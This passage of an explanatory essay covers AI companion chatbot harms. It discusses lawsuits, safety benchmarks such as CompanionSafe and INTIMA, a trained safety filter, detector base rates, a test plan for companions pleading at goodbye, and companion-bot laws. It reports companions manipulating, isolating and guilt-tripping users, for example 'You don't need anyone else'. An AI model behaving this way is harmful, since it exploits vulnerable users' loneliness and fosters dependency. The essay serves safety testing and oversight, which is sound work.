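Under California's standard jury instructions, a jury in the Raines' case would decide whether the defect was a "substantial factor" in this particular harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. It would not have to decide whether chatbots cause suicide in general. The defect needn't be the only cause, and the family need only show that its account is more likely true than not.

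Earlier illness isn't a complete defence, because the law generally holds defendants responsible for the harm they cause even if the victim was already unusually vulnerable to it. This matters for suits such as the one in Carroll (2026), *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, in which a man with bipolar disorder says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.

Whether a product is defective is a separate question from whether it caused a death, since a defective product may have played no part in a given death, and a well-made kitchen knife can contribute to one. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the family shows that the design caused the harm, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater. Uncertainty about how many people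 ChatGPT has helped could therefore count against OpenAI in court, whereas a scientist would leave the question open.

The two kinds of finding can even point in opposite directions. Suppose a study showed that a feature multiplies users' risk of suicide by R. If the feature only adds deaths, the share of deaths among those users that are due to it is

(R − 1) ÷ R

If R is 1.5, the feature accounts for one death in three. Scientists would rightly say that the feature kills people, but a family could not show from that figure alone that it more likely than not caused their relative's death. They would need an R above 2. A family with a revealing chat log might still win its case, even if no study had measured R.

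Designers wouldn't learn what to change from a verdict for the Raines, either. The families' lawyers blame memory, humanlike manner, sycophancy, prompts to keep talking and constant availability together, and hundreds of millions of people used a product with the same features. Researchers may learn more from the evidence uncovered in the litigation. The lawyers expect to go through terabytes of OpenAI's data, which could include how the company tested these features and what it knew about long conversations. If the Raines settle as Garcia did, much of that may never become public.

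## How can a classification of harms guide tests before release?

Lawsuits begin after someone has died or lost touch with reality. To find the fault earlier, a company has to turn a category such as "manipulation" into test conversations that its companion can pass or fail. Tests that score a single reply miss harms that build up over time, as with Maya's nightly pleas. They also miss cases where a companion behaves well in its first reply and badly in its fifth.

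### From 13 categories to 1,300 conversations

*CompanionSafe*, by researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, starts from Zhang and colleagues' 13 types of harmful behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 split these into 135 test points, each describing one thing a companion might do, and the researchers reviewed every one by hand. Hate speech has 18 test points, manipulation has 8 and infidelity has 6. One manipulation point is denying a user's accurate memories until they doubt themselves. Pleas like those of Maya's companion would also count as manipulation.

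The team then used software to combine attributes such as age, mood and number of close friends into 39,000 fictional candidate users. GPT-4o removed the impossible ones, such as a married schoolchild, and the team drew 100 users for each of the 13 types. GPT-4o also wrote a companion to suit each user, such as a protective friend or a possessive lover, and a scenario that gave the companion a chance to fail.

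Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played the users. It was told which failure to look for and to keep pressing if the companion deflected. The model playing the companion received only its character description and the chat so far. Each scenario was run separately with one, three, five and seven replies from the companion. Claude Sonnet 5 marked a conversation unsafe if any reply clearly showed the target behaviour. Its verdicts agreed closely with human verdicts on a sample of 390 conversations (kappa 0.95).

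The table shows the percentage of conversations that were unsafe.

| Model | Maker | 1 reply | 3 replies | 5 replies | 7 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 1.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 3.5 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 3.7 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Xiaomi | 2.7 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 2.6 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 18.5 |
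| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Google | 9.0 | 20.1 | 27.4 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 12.0 | 25.6 | 32.8 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 16.9 | 35.1 | 44.1 | 49.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | ByteDance | 23.2 | 39.7 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 23.0 | 40.5 | 51.3 | 57.9 |
| Average | | 9.8 | 19.7 | 25.1 | 28.1 |

Of the seven-reply conversations that went wrong, 84% did so after the first reply, so a test that stopped at the first reply would have missed them.

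A longer conversation has more replies that can go wrong, so this doesn't show that the models became less safe as the conversation went on. The paper's figures imply that about 6% of the conversations that were still safe failed at each of the second and third replies, 5% at each of the fourth and fifth, and 3% at each of the sixth and seventh. The risk per reply fell, partly because the weakest models had already failed. Seven replies are too few to show whether safeguards weaken in much longer conversations.

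The researchers also conclude that even the safest models remain vulnerable to harms specific to relationships. Across the five models with the lowest overall rates, the four relational types of harm (disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity) had an average failure rate of 9.5%, compared with 6.4% for the other nine types. Nearly all of that gap comes from infidelity, at 18.6%. The other three relational types average 6.5%, about the same as the nine non-relational types. A companion that confesses to a crush can hurt someone, but developers should give other harms higher priority.

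These scores are for models, not for companion products, which add their own instructions and filters. Each test also covers only one short conversation, so a companion that made one mild plea every evening could pass them all.

### A filter trained on the failures

The researchers trained Meta's Llama Guard 3 on the unsafe conversations to make a filter called CompanionGuard. They made two examples from each conversation, a safe one that ended with the companion's last reply before the first unsafe one, and an unsafe one that continued through the unsafe reply. This should teach the filter to react to what the companion does rather than to a user who keeps pushing. They used 16,846 examples for training and 857 others for testing.

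CompanionGuard classified 73.5% of the test examples correctly, compared with 46.7% for Llama Guard when given only a written description of the categories. CompanionGuard wrongly flagged 27% of the safe examples, compared with 46% for a version trained on whole conversations. Its accuracy and false-positive rate imply that it caught about 74% of the unsafe examples. It recognised control and infidelity fairly well (F1 of 0.78 and 0.76) but was much weaker on manipulation (0.46) and disregard (0.24).

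Its training labels may contain errors. About 9.8% of single-reply conversations were unsafe, but only about 4.6% of seven-reply conversations on the same scenarios seem to have become unsafe at the first reply. One explanation is that the judge quoted the clearest violation and passed over a milder, earlier one. If so, some of the "safe" training examples contained an unsafe reply.

The filter also did worse on real conversations. On 1,391 dialogues between people and companions, its F1 for spotting unsafe replies fell from 0.77 to 0.42. Its accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 73.1% for the original Llama Guard, and a program that called everything safe would have scored 69.8%. The filter did better on the Replika conversations that Ren and colleagues collected, with an F1 of 0.59. Training on simulated failures therefore helps, but a filter may work less well with a company's real customers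 than with simulated ones.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a much better filter would struggle with rare behaviour. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful replies (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of harmless ones (its specificity), and 1% of replies are harmful. Out of 10,000 replies, 100 are harmful and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless replies, which is 495. The share of its alarms that are right is

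90 ÷ (90 + 495) = 15%

Real rates can be far lower than 1%. The Decoder reports that an Anthropic study of conversations with Claude found emotional attachment in about 1 in 1,200 interactions, and reliance or dependency in about 1 in 2,500.

| Detector | How common the behaviour is | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 1 in 100 | 15% |
| Same | 1 in 1,200 | 1.5% |
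| Same | 1 in 2,500 | 0.7% |
| CompanionGuard (about 74% and 73%) | 1 in 100 | 2.7% |

Rare behaviour can still affect many people. According to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations showing heightened emotional attachment in a given week. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people.

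One way to reduce the share of false alarms is to test only where the behaviour is likely. De Freitas and colleagues found that 37% of replies to goodbyes in five companion apps were manipulative. If a company ran the same detector on those replies, catching 90% of the manipulative ones and correctly clearing 95% of the others, about 91% of the replies it flagged would be manipulative.

The detector can also measure how common something is even when most of its alarms are wrong:

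true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the first example, the detector flags 5.85% of replies, and (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) recovers the true rate of 1%. But the result depends heavily on an accurate false-alarm rate. If the company believed that rate was 5.5% instead of 5%, it would calculate a true rate of only 0.4%. The company needs much stronger evidence to interrupt a user because of one alarm than to compare two versions of a companion by counting alarms.

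### Testing apps and testing single prompts

Juneja and Lomidze tested finished apps rather than bare models. They ran Replika through its ordinary web interface, using paid accounts set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode, so their results reflect any safeguards the company had added. Each simulated user first had 40 exchanges about family, work and hobbies, because a companion may respond differently to a new user than to one it has talked with before. The risky scenarios followed, with up to 15 turns each. A second model checked each of the simulated user's messages before it was sent and had it rewritten if it was out of character.

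This method found a problem close to Maya's. In the scenario where a depressed user withdrew from other people, 46.9% of Replika's replies were harmful. One was "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." This reply sounds kind, so a filter for hostile or explicit language would miss it.

The labels may be unreliable. GPT-5 labelled replies as harmful or harmless, and its labels matched the researchers' on 86.8% of a sample of 250. But if about 15% of the sample was harmful, as in the full data, labelling every reply harmless would have given about 85% agreement. The 86.8% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5 identifies harmful replies.

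*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) took a simpler approach. The researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, studied 53 Reddit posts about companionship with ChatGPT and identified behaviours such as grieving, naming the chatbot and preferring it to people. Three language models turned these behaviours into 368 prompts, such as a user saying that the chatbot is the only one who understands them. Another model then rated each answer to the prompts for four traits that reinforce companionship (excessive agreement, humanlike claims, isolating the user and keeping them talking) and four that set boundaries, such as suggesting human support.

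All four models tested, Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries. The rarest reinforcing trait was trying to isolate the user. Kaffee and colleagues also conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable, but their comparison of the models is more mixed. Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship. When users disclosed a vulnerability, it was among the least likely to set boundaries, while o3-mini and Phi-4 did so more often.

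INTIMA is useful for comparing how models talk about relationships, but its score for reinforcing companionship doesn't measure harm. A model that tells a lonely man it is glad to talk to him scores higher, even though this may do him good. INTIMA also tests only single prompts, so it can't show whether warmth turns into pressure later in a conversation. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied the same ratings to replies in longer conversations and used three models as judges instead of one. All three gave different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases, though models that agree can still share the same mistake.

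### What companies publish

OpenAI added emotional reliance to its published safety tests in October 2025. The test measures how often the model avoids replies that break company policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The newer version, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), uses simulated users in extended conversations and counts every reply.

In those conversations, 96.1% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol met the policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI treats the two results as comparable, though violations rose from 1.1% to 3.9% of replies. OpenAI built the tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The document doesn't include sample conversations, so an outsider can't tell whether "I'll be lonely without you" would count as a violation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports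 better results on emotional reliance for users under 18 and states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

Anthropic publishes less on this subject. The mental health tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have one heading for suicide and self-harm and one for disordered eating, but none for emotional reliance. In related tests, Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of requests involving a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. It later reported that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for guidance about relationships. That is an improvement, but a companion willing to tell Maya she was wrong about her sister could still beg her not to leave.

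The rates for Replika and Character.AI come from Juneja and Lomidze, who had to automate a web browser because most companion apps don't give researchers direct access. They couldn't see what the companies had tested internally.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Test results can depend heavily on which model plays the user. *CompanionSafe* ran the same 130 set-ups with different simulated users, and 19% of conversations were unsafe when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, compared with 5% when GPT-4o mini did. The ranking of two companion models also changed. GPT-5.6 Luna failed less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash against one simulated user (3% versus 7%) but slightly more often against another (6.9% versus 6.2%). This reversal could be chance, because each figure rests on about 130 conversations, but the difference between 19% and 5% is much too large to be chance.

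The team picked the simulated user that produced the most failures. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes the failure percentages a poor guide to what customers will experience. Real users get bored, make jokes and stop chatting to sleep. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, most of the people who kept chatting only repeated that they were leaving.

Juneja and Lomidze checked their simulated users by having them fill in standard questionnaires for depression, anxiety and similar conditions. All scored in the severe or clinical range. These scores show that the model followed its instructions, but not that it talks to a companion as a depressed person would. Juneja and Lomidze describe the simulated users as suitable for stress tests, not as replicas of real people.

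OpenAI's simulated and online tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave different results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% to 90.1% with the model. In the online test, with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The simulation may have exaggerated the problem, or the failures may occur in conversations too rare for the online test to detect. OpenAI gives no figures for the online test and says it is investigating the discrepancy.

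It is harder to tell whether a benchmark score predicts anything about people's lives. *CompanionSafe*, *INTIMA* and the tests by Juneja and Lomidze measure what a chatbot writes, and none of them compares its scores with what later happened to users. Tests with simulated users can't measure effects such as a person spending less time with friends.

Researchers could start with Kirk and colleagues' five versions of Llama, because people have already used each one for a month in a randomised trial. They could score the versions on a benchmark and check whether users of the higher-scoring versions became more attached. But the warm and cold versions left people with the same average emotional health, so the comparison could validate a test of attachment but not one of harm. Companies hold most of the data needed for better validation, which is one reason Linthicum and co-authors call for shared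 benchmarks and for partnerships between companies and academic researchers.

### A test plan for pleading at goodbye

The following plan is a synthesis. Its parts come from different studies, and the thresholds are illustrations that a company would need to adapt.

| Step | What the company does | Where the method comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Defines a plea and counts it per goodbye | De Freitas and colleagues |
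| Simulated users | Has simulated users chat and leave, over many sessions | *CompanionSafe*; Juneja and Lomidze |
| Human check | Has people label a sample without knowing which version they are reading | The human checks in both studies, with blinding added |
| Consenting trial | Gives volunteers a version with or without pleas, at random | Kirk and colleagues; Akbulut and colleagues |
| Staged release | Releases to a small share of users and pauses at a set limit | OpenAI's online experiments, with a stopping rule like those in medical trials |
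| Monitoring | Keeps counting after launch and after every update | OpenAI; Nguyen and colleagues on recurring patterns |

A plea could be any reply to a goodbye in which the companion acts hurt or needy, or asks the user to stay. "See you tomorrow" wouldn't count. The company should count hooks, such as "one more thing before you go," separately because they kept people chatting longest in the farewell experiment. It also needs to measure both the share of goodbyes that get a plea and the share of users who get one at three or more of ten goodbyes. If 10% of goodbyes get a plea, every user might get one occasionally, or a tenth of users might get one every night, which is closer to Maya's pattern.

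A test could have 300 simulated users each hold ten conversations with the finished app, including its memory and filters. Half the users would try to provoke a plea to stay, and the other half would just say goodbye, which gives a better idea of ordinary use. If 300 independent goodbyes produced no pleas, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300, a standard rule for 95% confidence).

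An automated judge flags 200 of the 3,000 goodbyes. People read all 200, along with a random 400 of the 2,800 that it passed. They find that 150 of the flagged replies are real pleas, and so are 4 of the 400 others. The estimated total is

150 + (4 ÷ 400 × 2,800) = 178 pleas, or 5.9% of goodbyes

Without the second sample, the company would have missed 28 of them. It should also report the two halves separately, since the rate among users who were trying to provoke a plea could be much higher than the 5.9% average.

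If the tests show that a companion pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye, the simplest response is to remove the behaviour and run the tests again. A trial on people makes sense if the current product already pleads and the company believes that users want it to. Volunteers would know that some versions might upset them, and half would get a version without the pleas. With 175 people per group, the trial could detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in how long they stay after saying goodbye, but it could easily miss a modest effect on loneliness or on how many evenings they spend with friends.

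The company then releases the new version to perhaps 1% of users, chosen at random. It sets a limit before the release, such as pleas at no more than 1% of goodbyes. Each week, people check 1,000 random goodbyes from users who have agreed to this, and the company pauses the release if they find 16 or more pleas. A version exactly at the limit would trigger a pause by chance in about 5% of weeks, and a version with twice that rate would trigger one in about 84%. Over four weeks, the chance of a needless pause at the limit grows to about 18%, which is worth risking to catch a bad version early. The company should stop the release at once if, for example, a companion pleads with someone who has just mentioned suicide. Whoever can order the pause shouldn't also be responsible for how long people spend in the app.

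After the full launch, the company would keep checking goodbyes, especially when it changes the model or adds characters. An average across all characters could hide one that pleads constantly. The company should also look at complaints, though few of them are likely to mention hooks.

### What the law requires

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii had taken effect by September 2026. The laws mostly require companies to disclose that users are talking to AI, protect minors and respond to users in crisis.

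A companion could meet the requirements of California's SB 243 and New York's first companion law and still plead with Maya every night. SB 243 requires companies to publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When a company knows that users are minors, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take steps against sexually explicit material. New York's law also requires a procedure for suicidal users, along with regular reminders that the companion isn't human.

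New York's second law comes much closer to her case, but it covers only children. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bans 12 categories of features for users under 18. These include building emotional dependency and pretending to be human, and violations carry penalties of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Levy (2026) adds in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that a company could have to shut down its chatbot or destroy data.

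In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, Brinsa (2026) describes a memo from the bill's sponsor about chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, which makes the users feel guilty and keeps them talking. Maya's companion does nearly the same thing. Brinsa also argues that the law can apply to general-purpose assistants, and that users will get the child's version until they prove they are adults.

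| Rule | Harms it names | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Suicide and self-harm; sexual material for minors; mistaking AI for a person | Not required |
| California, law of September 2026 | Risks to children | Yearly published assessment and independent audit |
| New York, first law | Suicide and self-harm; mistaking AI for a person | Not required |
| New York, second law | For minors: emotional dependency, self-harm, sexual talk, pretending to be human and others | Bans features instead |
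| China, draft rules of December 2025 | Emotional manipulation, dependence, self-harm | Security assessment when a service launches |
| EU AI Act | Manipulation, or exploiting a vulnerability, that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Only for "high-risk" systems, which don't include companions as such |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Harm to children and teenagers | Asks how companies test, but doesn't require it |

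China's draft comes closest to requiring a test before release. It would require companies to carry out a security assessment when they launch a humanlike service or change one substantially, and to report the result to the authorities. It would also forbid them from designing a service to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. A company would struggle to show that it had complied with this ban without examining how its companion behaves over time.

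Levy reports that California's newer law requires companies to assess a model's risks to children and show how they tried to remove those risks. A yearly assessment could still come months after a model's release unless the law ties it to the release.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation could in principle cover pleading, but a regulator would have to show that the pleading distorted people's behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. The evidence on pleading so far shows people staying in a chat half a minute longer. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry by ordering seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and test for harm to young users before and after release. If the commission publishes the answers, they could show whether any of the companies already tests for pleading.
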